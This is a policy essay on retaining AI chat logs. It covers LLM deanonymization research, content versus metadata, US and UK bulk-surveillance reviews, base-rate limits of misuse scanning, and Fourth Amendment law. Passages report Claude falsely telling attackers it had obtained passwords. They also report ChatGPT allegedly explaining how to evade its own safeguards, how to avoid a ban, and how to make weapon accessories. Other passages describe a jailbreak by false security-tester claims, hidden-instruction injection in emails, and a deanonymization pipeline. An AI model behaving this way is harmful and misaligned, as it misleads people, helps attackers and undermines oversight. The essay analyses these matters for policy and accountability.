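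### Can a company remove the names and keep the text?

A law could instead require companies to keep conversations but replace users' names with codes. This would preserve far more evidence, but language models have made it a weak protection.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether AI could identify people from what they had written. Their subjects were 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts, and the researchers removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. They gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

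Another of their experiments used text much closer to a chatbot log. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of 125 interviews in which an AI system asked scientists about their work. The researchers ran their agent on the transcripts of the 33 scientists who had discussed past research, and judged that it correctly identified nine and misidentified two. They had to check the matches by hand, so the exact success rate is uncertain.

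For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues used four steps. One model extracts revealing details from the text, such as jobs, places and interests. A search over numerical representations of those details finds the most similar candidates. More capable models then compare the best candidates with the original text, and the system uses a confidence score to decide whether to name anyone. When matching LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, this method found 45 percent of the true matches at 99 percent precision. An older method that compared fixed attributes, such as cities and employers, found 0.1 percent.

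People who publish a link to their LinkedIn profile are not trying hard to hide, and the researchers acknowledge that their method would probably succeed less often with people who are. The method also needs public information to match against. It did much worse when it had only Reddit users' opinions about films, finding 8.5 percent of matches at 90 percent precision. But the share it found rose with the number of films a person had mentioned in both sets of posts, from 3 percent for one film to 48 percent for ten or more.

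The amount of text tied to one person therefore matters for "de-identified" chat logs, such as the 20 million ChatGPT conversations that a US court ordered OpenAI to hand over in a copyright case. If a company gives each user a permanent code, all of that person's conversations form a single profile, and a job mentioned in March can be combined with a child's school mentioned in June. A new code for every conversation would make identification harder, but it would also hide the connection between ten innocent-looking questions that one person asked over several weeks while trying to build a weapon.

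Pseudonyms don't reliably protect metadata either. *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* concerns records of who contacted whom and when, usually with pseudonyms in place of names. As its title indicates, the pattern of contacts can remain identifiable long afterwards.

Language models have also weakened Felten's contrast between call records, which are easy to search, and conversations, which are hard to interpret. In 2013 that difficulty gave people some practical protection against mass analysis of content. Chats are already text, and a model can now sort them by meaning. As Just Security points out, an analyst can start with a trait, such as being likely to attend a protest, and ask a model to find everyone in a dataset who seems to have it. The model may be wrong about some of them. A store of chats is therefore as easy to search as call records, and it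 also contains everything the users wrote.

### Five hard cases

The text of a conversation is content. The digital rights group EFF compares chat logs to emails and diaries, and gives the example of someone asking how to escape an abusive relationship. Other entries in a log are harder to classify. One useful test is to imagine replacing the words of the conversation with different words of the same length. An entry that would stay the same is probably metadata, while one that depends on what the words mean carries content, even if it is only a number.

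| Log entry | Invented example | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | 40 tokens in, 900 out | Metadata |
| Safety classifier's score | "Biological weapons: 0.93" | Content |
| Chat summary | "Asked how to leave a violent partner" | Content |
| Tool call naming a website | Opened a clinic's booking page at 21:14 | Metadata for the site's name and the time; content for search terms and form entries |
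| Agent's chain of thought | "She says her husband has died, so the refund deadline may not apply" | Content |

A *token count* measures length, so it passes the test, but it can still reveal content when a service has a narrow purpose. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier research in which the number of tokens in an answer helped identify the language of a translation or the result of a classification. If a medical screening tool writes one line for a negative result and a page for a positive one, the token count of each answer shows which result it gave.

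A safety classifier's score reveals something about a conversation's content, even though it looks like metadata because it is a number attached to the conversation. A computer produced the score by analysing the words, and its label states the suspected subject. Under the 2025 policy described earlier, Anthropic could keep the scores of flagged chats for up to seven years, longer than the chats themselves. A novelist whose question about anthrax triggered the classifier might then have a high score on file and no transcript to explain it.

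A summary leaves out most of the words but keeps the meaning. It can also keep enough detail to identify the author. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified some Hacker News users from only summaries of their posts.

The *tool call* is the most difficult case because it belongs to two communications. It is content in the exchange between the user and the agent, since it is part of what the model wrote in response to a request. In the exchange between the agent and the website, the site's name is metadata because it works like a dialled number. The split in the table follows the second view. A full web address often includes the words someone searched for, so a log limited to metadata would have to cut everything after the site's name. Even the shortened address would raise the problem described in the Stanford study, since a visit to a cardiology clinic's website is about as revealing as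 a call to the clinic.

An agent's chain of thought is content because it restates the request and often adds inferences about the person. An agent's reasoning about a software bug inside an AI company is also content, although it may not mention any member of the public. Whether an entry is content doesn't determine whether it is private, so a law based only on the distinction between content and metadata would protect some source code more strictly than a list of clinic websites someone's agent had visited.

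### What would a metadata-only log show an investigator?

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) divides the information needed to explain an AI incident into technical and organisational context. Technical context includes how people used the system, what its agents did, and changes to the agents' tasks or permissions. Organisational context includes safeguards, approvals and changes made after release. A metadata-only law could leave most of the organisational records intact, because they contain little of what users wrote.

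With a metadata-only log, investigators could see which account and model version were involved in an incident, when each action took place, and how many other customers used the same version. They could also spot an account that sent thousands of requests in an hour, or an agent that opened a database outside its permissions.

Suppose the shop's refund agent from the earlier example pays £4,000 to the wrong person. A metadata-only log might show that it received an email at 14:02, looked up an order at 14:03 and made the payment at 14:04. An investigator could then rule out a member of staff having made the payment by hand. But the log would look the same whether the agent had misread the refund policy, acted on a customer's lie or followed instructions hidden in the email, and the shop would need a different fix for each.

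Complaints raise a similar problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. If a user complains that a chatbot encouraged him one evening to stop taking his medicine, an investigator can use metadata to confirm that he used it that evening and for how long. But unless he saved the conversation, the investigator has only his word for what the chatbot told him.

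Obama described a system in which the government used metadata to find leads, then needed a judge's permission to listen to calls. This can work when a suspect will make more calls. But an investigator of an AI accident needs to read a conversation that has already ended, and can't do so even with a judge's permission if the company kept only the metadata.

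## How useful were bulk records, and are AI logs more useful?

The American phone records programme contributed little to counterterrorism. The Oversight Board, which saw the classified files, found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to investigating a threat to the United States. A British review two years later found that a similar store of records had been crucial to the security services, but that store was broader and the reviewer applied a different test. AI logs are likely to be useful for investigating a known incident or checking a developer's claims. They are much less promising for finding dangerous people among a billion users, because false alarms would far outnumber real ones.

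### How the Oversight Board tested the success stories

After the Snowden disclosures, intelligence officials listed 54 counterterrorism events in which surveillance had "contributed to a success story". The list covered both the phone records and Section 702, and only 12 of the events involved the phone records. The Board studied those 12 using classified material and officials' answers to its questions. It asked what the records had contributed, and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting particular people's records.

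Bulk collection had three possible advantages over such requests. Analysts could get results almost at once. They could search back five years, whereas phone companies only had to keep records for 18 months. They could see the contacts of a suspect's contacts without making a new request for each person. The Board found no evidence that any of these advantages had produced a concrete result that investigators could not have achieved otherwise.

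In five of the 12 cases, the records helped show that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection. The Board accepted that this could save investigators time, but questioned whether it justified collecting the whole country's phone records. In the other seven, the records added or confirmed details about suspects, but the FBI had nearly always learned the same things by other means.

Officials often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway as evidence that bulk phone records were useful. The NSA discovered the plot by intercepting emails in which Najibullah Zazi asked an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan how to mix explosives. The phone records' only concrete contribution was a previously unknown phone number belonging to one of Zazi's associates, Adis Medunjanin. The FBI already knew of Medunjanin's connection to the plot. It did not arrest him until January 2010, months after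 Zazi had abandoned the plot, so finding the number quickly made no apparent difference.

### The Moalin investigation

The records arguably helped to identify an unknown terrorism suspect in only one case. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a Somali phone number because it was associated with al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group. Analysts found an indirect link to a number in San Diego and told the FBI, which realised that this number was connected to investigations already under way. The FBI identified the user as Basaaly Moalin through database checks and a national security letter, a demand for records that needs no judge's approval.

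The FBI had investigated Moalin several years earlier and closed the case for lack of information. This time it found that he and three other men were sending money to al-Shabaab. A jury convicted all four in 2013. An appeals court later upheld the convictions but found that the phone records programme had broken the law.

The NSA's tip prompted the new investigation, but the Board thought the FBI might well have noticed the San Diego number anyway, because it was a common link between open cases. The NSA had started from one known foreign number, so the government could have asked phone companies for that number's contacts, then for those contacts' own contacts. The Board acknowledged that this would probably have taken longer and might have been less likely to find the link. None of the four men was charged with planning an attack.

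### The dissenters' case

At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, Senator Chuck Grassley noted that the Board had split 3–2 along party lines over whether the programme was illegal and should end. The two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the majority had undervalued the records.

Brand argued that a preventive programme could be justified even if it had not yet stopped an attack. In her view, its main benefit was that analysts would have the records immediately if a large plot emerged, when they might have little time to trace suspects across several phone companies. She believed the records could have helped to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. In early 2000 one of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know the caller was in the United States.

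The majority replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a US visa, but had not told the FBI. On this view, the agencies had failed to share information they already had. The majority was also sceptical that the programme would prove useful later, since it had given no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square.

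Cook thought the majority had focused too much on foiled plots, because records could also help investigators set priorities, confirm other intelligence and rule out threats. But she agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its potential risks to privacy. She also wanted intelligence agencies to find better ways to measure usefulness.

Brand's insurance argument is hard to refute with past results, because the emergency she had in mind had not happened. For that reason, the same argument could justify keeping almost any kind of record indefinitely. The argument is incomplete without an estimate of how much the records would help in an emergency, and the 12 cases gave little reason to expect that they would help much.

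Both dissenters also doubted that leaving the records with phone companies would solve the privacy problem. Companies might delete the records unless required by law to keep them, and Brand warned that such a requirement could make the data available for many purposes besides national security. Her warning applies equally to AI logs. The 2015 reform did not require companies to keep the records. The new arrangement cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation.

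### Why a British review found more value

In 2016 the British government asked David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to examine four bulk powers in a bill before Parliament. MI5, the domestic security service, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, were already using one of them, bulk acquisition, to collect communications metadata. In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016), Anderson concluded that this power had been crucial in countering terrorism, espionage and weapons proliferation, and had almost certainly saved lives.

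MI5 gave Anderson's team 25 case studies of bulk acquisition. The team read intelligence reports from the time and questioned staff who knew the operations. In seven cases, MI5 had used the data to identify someone. Three revealed a real terrorist threat, two revealed a threat of espionage, one led to a known hoaxer, and one led to a person MI5 judged harmless. In another case, MI5 used the data to learn quickly about the people behind the failed attacks in London and the attack on Glasgow airport in 2007, while further attacks were still possible.

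Anderson did not dispute the Oversight Board's finding about the American programme, but argued that it did not apply to the British one because the two programmes differed in several ways.

| | American phone records programme | British bulk acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Phone call records from certain companies, without mobile location | Potentially emails, texts, internet calls and location as well |
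| Purpose | Counterterrorism | Counterterrorism, espionage, weapons proliferation and serious crime |
| Searches | Contact chaining from a number that met the suspicion standard | A wider range of analysis, with no equivalent suspicion standard |
| Storage | Five years | One year |
| Scale of use | About 300 seed numbers in 2012 | 20,042 applications by MI5 alone in 2015 |

The reviewers also applied different tests, so a programme could pass Anderson's and fail the Board's. The Board looked for unique value and weighed it against the loss of privacy. Anderson asked whether the data had made a "significant contribution" to identifying a threat, understanding it or acting on it, and whether less intrusive methods could have achieved the same result. The government left it to Parliament, not Anderson, to judge whether the benefits justified the intrusion.

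The different tests probably explain only part of the disagreement. Anderson also considered alternatives, and records that repeated what the FBI already knew would probably not have met his standard. The British agencies had more kinds of data and used them far more often.

However, outsiders have limited ways to check Anderson's conclusion. The agencies chose the case studies, and secrecy prevented him from publishing which kinds of company supplied the data or exactly how the agencies used it. MI5 managers also told his team that without bulk data, they would use other methods to stop a threat. They considered the data crucial because it quickly gave them the knowledge they needed.

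Much of that speed came from combining several companies' records in one database, so analysts did not have to query each company separately. Anderson acknowledged that the case for bulk acquisition might weaken if officials could search the companies' separate databases as if they were one. An AI developer already holds the logs of its own service, so an investigator interested in one chatbot has less need for a government copy.

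Under Section 702, the NSA can collect the content of particular people's messages. Anderson reports that the same Oversight Board found this power much more valuable than the phone records. More than a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism included information from it. The Board found this unsurprising, since the NSA had a reason to target each person. AI logs also contain content, but like the phone records they cover everyone, so their usefulness depends heavily on whether the investigator already knows where to look.

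### Searching for unknown dangerous users

AI companies already scan their services for misuse, and sometimes find people they did not know about. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The attacks had succeeded in a small number of cases, and Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers had told the model they worked for a security company and were testing defences. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. It traced the companies partly through internet addresses and other metadata.

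Both groups left distinctive patterns, such as sustained attacks on computer networks or thousands of coordinated accounts. A person who will later commit violence is much harder to recognise. Novelists, students, gamers and frightened people also write about weapons and killing, and someone planning an attack may write very little about it.

Suppose a developer has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are dangerous. An automated classifier detects 99 percent of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It would produce:

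- true alarms: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- false alarms: 999,999,000 × 0.001 = 999,999
- share of alarms that are true: 990 ÷ 1,000,989, or about 0.1 percent

The classifier would flag about 1,010 harmless people for every dangerous person it found. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each flagged account, checking them all would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 90 years of full-time work. The company could split this work among many reviewers, but they would still have to pick out the 990 dangerous people from a million who had all written something alarming.

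These assumptions are generous, since nobody has shown that a classifier can predict violence from chats with anything like this accuracy. A second, equally accurate classifier could help. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, both would flag about 980 dangerous people and 1,000 harmless ones. But the mistakes would probably be related, because a crime novelist whom one classifier wrongly flags is likely to be flagged by another.

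Keeping logs longer would not remove the problem either. A longer history might help a classifier distinguish a novelist from an attacker, but it would also be more likely to contain something harmless that looks suspicious. The NSA at least started each search from a phone number that its staff had a specific reason to suspect, whereas a scan of every AI user would start without a suspect.

### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

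On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people at home and at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (AFP, *Canadian province prepares lawsuit against OpenAI after school mass shooting*, 2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated checks and human reviewers identified violent content. The company considered telling the police but decided that the chats did not show a credible or imminent plan to cause serious harm. It contacted the police only after the attack.

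The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI said it discovered after police released the attacker's name. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), a later press investigation alleged that ChatGPT had given advice on avoiding another ban.

OpenAI's search for dangerous users had found the account eight months before the attack, and its staff had discussed the risk. As with Mihdhar, the information did not reach the people who might have acted on it. A law requiring OpenAI to keep everyone's chats longer would not have changed the decision in June 2025. A narrower duty to keep identifying details from accounts banned for violence might have made the second account easier to find.

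OpenAI later loosened its criteria for contacting the police and said it would have reported the account under the new rules. The attacker's account stands out now because of what happened later, so this does not prove that the old criteria were unreasonable. To judge them, an outsider would need to know how many other people OpenAI had banned for similar chats and how many of those people went on to hurt anyone. In the invented example, a company that reported every alarm would send the police a million names.

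### Investigating a known incident

After an attack, the investigator usually has a name, an account or at least a short list of suspects. Suppose the police have narrowed their search to 20 accounts, one of which belongs to a dangerous person. The classifier from the earlier example would have a 99 percent chance of flagging that account and would produce an average of 19 × 0.001 = 0.019 false alarms. About 98 percent of its alarms would be correct, because the same classifier is now sorting 20 accounts instead of a billion. With so few accounts, the police could also read the conversations themselves.

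The main unanswered questions about the Tumbler Ridge attack concern what ChatGPT said. *Mother Jones*, an American magazine, reported in September 2026 that the chatbot had explained how to get around its own safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) noted that the magazine did not describe its sources. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described another media report, from November, alleging that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories, and had engaged in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack.

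Full logs could show whether these exchanges took place, whether ChatGPT first refused, and how specific its advice was, but not whether the attacker would have acted without that advice.

The developers' own investigations also depended on content. After detecting the hacking group in 2025, Anthropic spent about ten days working out which accounts were involved and how far the operation extended, and it warned affected organisations. It also found that Claude had sometimes told the attackers it had obtained passwords that did not work. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign against dissidents. OpenAI's investigators matched events in those reports to real activity online, including a false announcement of one dissident's death. Most of the campaign had not involved ChatGPT, so the ChatGPT records were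 useful as evidence of what had happened elsewhere.

The base-rate calculation is therefore not a reason to avoid using logs in this way. But an investigator can only read a log that someone has kept, and nobody knows in advance which user's log will matter. Anderson quotes the US National Academy of Sciences making the same point about bulk collection, which keeps a record of the past that is useful when an old event takes on new importance. This is a reason to keep many innocent people's logs for some period, but it does not settle how long. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a 30-day limit would have erased the chats from June 2025 long before the attack, unless the company kept flagged conversations for longer.

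### Checking a developer's claims

Outsiders could use the log to check OpenAI's statement that the chats did not meet its threshold for contacting the police, but they have had difficulty doing so. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* when the province sued the company in California. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the province's privacy commissioner separately ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, and that OpenAI asked a court to review the order. A retention duty alone would not resolve these disputes, because they are about access.

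In developers' misuse reports, as with the intelligence agencies' 54 events, the organisation that ran the monitoring chose and described the successes. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its rules. That total does not show how many networks the company missed or how many harmless users it banned. Some security researchers also criticised Anthropic's report on the hacking group for leaving out technical traces that would have helped them verify it.

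The two surveillance reviews suggest how an outsider could test such reports. The Oversight Board took the agencies' own examples and asked what each record had added. Anderson also requested internal documents, including ones that might weaken the agencies' case, and received them unredacted. He thought papers written for frank internal discussion were harder to dismiss as self-serving. An auditor of an AI company could use both methods and review a sample of logs.

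An auditor can check a claimed error rate with a small sample of the whole store. Suppose the developer in the earlier example says its classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless users. An auditor could choose 10,000 users at random and review the ones it flagged. If the claim were true, the auditor would expect about 10 false alarms. If the true rate were 1 percent, there would be about 100, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

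The same sample could not test the claim that the classifier detects 99 percent of dangerous users, because at one dangerous user per million, 10,000 random users would include an average of 0.01 dangerous users. To test it, the auditor would have to create test accounts that imitate dangerous users, or examine cases discovered in other ways, such as Tumbler Ridge. Test accounts expose no real person's conversations, and the auditor could review the random sample on the company's premises without learning the users' names or taking a copy.

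## What would United States law allow?

Congress could probably require AI companies to keep interaction logs. It could also let a regulator inspect them, provided the company could first challenge the inspection before a neutral official. Police would probably need a warrant to read a user's conversations, especially after *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location records from Google. But that case was about location, and courts have not settled whether its reasoning protects conversations with an AI.

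### Two rulings against bulk collection

Two appeals courts found that the NSA's phone programme went beyond Section 215, and neither decided whether it was constitutional. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, considered Section 215's requirement that records be "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The government argued that all the call records were relevant because some would eventually help a terrorism investigation, and nobody could tell in advance which. The judges disagreed, saying that records had to be relevant to a particular investigation. They reasoned that the government's reading would also have let it collect everyone's financial and medical records, and that Congress would have to authorise such a large change clearly.

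The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, reached the same conclusion in *United States v. Moalin* (2020). It added that the programme may have violated the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures. It did not decide that question because the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial, so the convictions would stand either way.

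*Clapper* shows why a law on AI logs would need clear wording. For example, a court would be unlikely to read the FRONTIER Act's undefined phrase "supporting materials" as permission to copy every user's chats. Congress could overcome that objection by writing a clearer statute, but the statute would still have to comply with the Fourth Amendment.

### From dialled numbers to phone locations

A government demand for records is a search under the Fourth Amendment if it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Under the *third-party doctrine*, people have no such expectation for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a bank customer's cheques and deposit slips in *United States v. Miller* (1976), and to the numbers a robbery suspect dialled from a landline in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). The FISA court later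 relied on *Smith* to uphold the bulk collection of call records.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained, without a warrant, records of the phone masts that a suspect's mobile had connected to. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because the records revealed far more about the suspect's life than dialled numbers would have, and because he had not really chosen to share them. A phone generates these records whenever it is on, and few people can manage without one. The Court left *Smith* and *Miller* in force and did not decide whether police could obtain less than a week of location records without a warrant.

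*Chatrie* concerned a shorter period, and data that users had switched on themselves. On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, but they knew he had apparently been talking on a mobile phone. They obtained a *geofence warrant*, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a particular time. The data came from Google's Location History, which recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The search had three steps:

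1. Google gave police data, without names, on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
2. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including movements outside the circle.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whom a grand jury later charged with the robbery.

Six of the nine justices held that this was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, found Location History more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. It logged about 720 positions a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could estimate which floor of a building a phone was on. She also considered it more clearly the user's own, because people consulted and edited it like a journal. She compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard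 as theirs even when Google stores them.

The government argued that two hours of data was too little to matter. Kagan answered that two hours could show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that police could choose those hours from a record of all a person's movements. The government also argued that users had volunteered the data by turning the feature on. But Google had repeatedly prompted them to turn it on, sometimes warning that a device would not "work correctly" otherwise, and had not told them how often it would record their location. Kagan wrote that nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves opting in to something, so using an app in the ordinary way does not count as sharing private information that companies may freely pass to the government.

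Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote but would have abandoned the reasonable expectation of privacy test. He treated Location History as Chatrie's property, partly because Google's terms described it as the user's information and allowed him to edit, export or delete it.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joined him in part. He argued that Chatrie had voluntarily given his location to Google, as the customer in *Miller* had given his records to a bank, and that two hours of data centred on a public place had little in common with *Carpenter*. He also objected that the ruling would not help Chatrie, because police had relied on their warrant in good faith, and that Google had already changed its system. Since July 2025, Google has kept Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for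 that data.

The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Virginia. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found the second and third steps unconstitutional because police, not a magistrate, decided whose data to examine further. Police had first asked for further data and account details on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. It remains unclear whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), an analysis published by the University of North Carolina.

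### Does *Chatrie* protect chats?

A saved chat resembles the emails and documents that Kagan used as examples. The user can reopen it, continue it and usually delete it. It may also reveal more than a location record. Location History might show that a woman visited a clinic, while her chat might include the diagnosis, the medicine and her reasons for hiding both from her family. If a chatbot's terms say that users own their conversations, Gorsuch's property argument would help her too. Many people now use chatbots on their phones as routinely as they use maps.

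However, the holding covers only location information, and Alito wrote that a person's Google search history still falls "squarely within the third-party doctrine". The government could also distinguish chats from Location History. Kagan said that users had not truly shared their locations, in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use them. A chatbot user does want the company's system to use the prompt, because the system can't answer without it. It is not enough to reply that only a machine reads the prompt, because the caller in *Smith* lost protection by exposing the numbers to the phone company's equipment.

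This argument is too broad, though. People also want Google Maps to use their location and their email provider's software to filter spam. If any useful processing by a company removed constitutional protection, *Chatrie* would protect little beyond data that is simply stored. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, an analysis by a law firm that advises technology companies, predicts that courts will be more likely to protect data that users treat as their own or that reveals their personal activities. The text of a consumer chat fits both descriptions.

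Other parts of a log have weaker claims or different owners. The table gives a likely position for each, though none is settled law.

| Part of the log | Closest comparison | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a person's chat | Emails and documents stored by Google | Probably protected |
| Account name, internet address and session times | Numbers dialled in *Smith* | Probably unprotected |
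| Websites an agent visited for its user | Dialled numbers if the list is short, Location History if it is long | Unclear |
| Customer's email to a shop's AI agent | Letter to a business, which the business may hand over | Weak claim for the customer, stronger for the shop |
| Log of a model used inside its developer | Company's own business papers | Only the company is likely to have a claim |

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, published in May 2026, before the *Chatrie* decision, found no federal ruling on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories.

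### When a regulator inspects a business

Most proposals for AI oversight involve a regulator inspecting a company. Courts call this an *administrative search* and apply looser rules to it than to a police search.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' names, addresses, vehicles and payment methods, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could face six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. Five justices struck down the inspection rule because owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before facing a penalty. They did not rule on the record-keeping requirement, which the owners had not challenged.

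This is a modest safeguard. An officer could issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, without probable cause to believe the hotel had broken a rule. If the owner objected, an administrative law judge could rule on the objection. An officer who suspected the owner would alter the register could guard it in the meantime. The Supreme Court noted that federal agencies already had about 335 powers to issue such subpoenas.

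Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought random checks were reasonable because hotels would keep honest registers only if police could inspect them. The majority answered that a city could say the same of any record-keeping rule. Like a hotel with its register, an AI developer could alter or lose an embarrassing log. Under *Patel*, a regulator could guard against this by getting a warrant without telling the company first.

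Companies in "closely regulated" industries have less protection, and inspectors may not have to offer them a chance for review before an inspection. The Supreme Court has recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Even in these industries, the government must have a substantial interest, the inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. Frontier AI has no long history of inspection. Its regulators could cite the Court's reasoning on firearms dealing, which gave more weight to the danger than to a tradition of federal control, but a legislature would be unwise to rely on that argument.

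#### Scooters and hired cars

Two later cases concerned cities that demanded records without a specific reason. Los Angeles required scooter rental companies to report in real time where and when each trip began and ended, and to report its route within 24 hours. The reports did not name riders, but Justin Sanchez, a rider, sued, arguing that officials could identify riders by combining the reports with other data. Judge Hurwitz (2022), writing for a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel in *Sanchez v. LADOT*, rejected the claim. He reasoned that the third-party doctrine applied because Sanchez had knowingly given his location to the rental company, and that later inferring a rider's identity was not itself a search.

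*Chatrie* weakens part of that reasoning. Hurwitz stressed that Sanchez took an affirmative step each time he rented a scooter and that the city saw only separate trips, but the court in *Chatrie* rejected similar arguments that the user had opted in and that the data covered only a short period. The *Sanchez* ruling may still survive on its other grounds, since the data tracked scooters rather than people, and few people need a scooter to take part in modern life. A regulator that wanted AI logs without names would cite it. It would be a poor comparison for full transcripts, because their text can identify the writer and contains far more than the start and end of a trip.

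New York's rules for hired cars are closer in form to the NSA programme. Every month, companies must send the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission a record of every trip. Wheely, a car-booking company that advertises its respect for privacy, asked a federal court to block the rules. According to its *Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2026), the records identify the driver and vehicle and give the time of each pick-up and drop-off and its location to within about three feet. They leave out passengers' names, but many trips start or end at someone's home.

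Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the city on 10 April 2026, rejecting claims under the Fourth Amendment, the First Amendment and the Stored Communications Act, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026). According to Wheely, McMahon found that the hired-car industry is closely regulated and that the reporting scheme is reasonable. She also held that even if the industry were not closely regulated, companies could get the review *Patel* requires by suing the city in state court.

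The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Wheely, disputes each step. The Chamber, a business lobby, says that if a large number of regulations makes an industry closely regulated, governments can remove companies' rights by adding more rules. It calls the point about state courts circular. A company would go to court to argue that the rules were unconstitutional, and the judge would answer that they were constitutional because the company could go to court. The Chamber also doubts that the city needs every drop-off location to investigate complaints or tired drivers. It suggests that companies keep the records and that the city subpoena particular ones when it needs them.

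The circularity objection is hard to answer. In *Patel*, review meant a hotel could challenge a particular demand, but New York's rule fixes the demand in advance and applies it to every trip. McMahon saw that as an advantage because it leaves officials no discretion over whom to inspect. The rule does prevent favouritism and harassment, but it does so by giving the city everybody's records.

The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Wheely USA Inc v New York* (2026). McMahon's decision also came 11 weeks before *Chatrie*. Until the Second Circuit rules, *Wheely* offers only limited support for a law requiring that AI logs be sent to a regulator every month.

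In August 2026 the same appeals court ruled against a New York law that made delivery apps give restaurants their customers' names and contact details. According to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that represented DoorDash, the judges found that the law violated the First Amendment because it presumed every customer's consent. The law required sharing data with private businesses rather than a regulator, but AI companies could make a similar argument against broad disclosure of chats.

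### The Stored Communications Act

A statute may protect data that the Constitution does not. Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, partly because it feared that the third-party doctrine would leave data on companies' computers unprotected. The Act restricts disclosure by two kinds of provider. *Electronic communication services*, such as phone and email companies, let people send and receive messages. *Remote computing services* store or process data for the public.

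A chatbot does not fit neatly into either of the Stored Communications Act's two categories, electronic communication services and remote computing services. It processes text for the public, so it resembles a remote computing service. But the Act protects the contents held by such a service only if the provider may use them solely for storage and processing, so it might not protect users' chats if the developer trains models on them. A company whose agent sends emails for users could count as an electronic communication service, although that would not necessarily cover users' conversations with the agent. An AI developer's logs of its own internal models are probably outside the Act, because the developer is not providing a service to the public.

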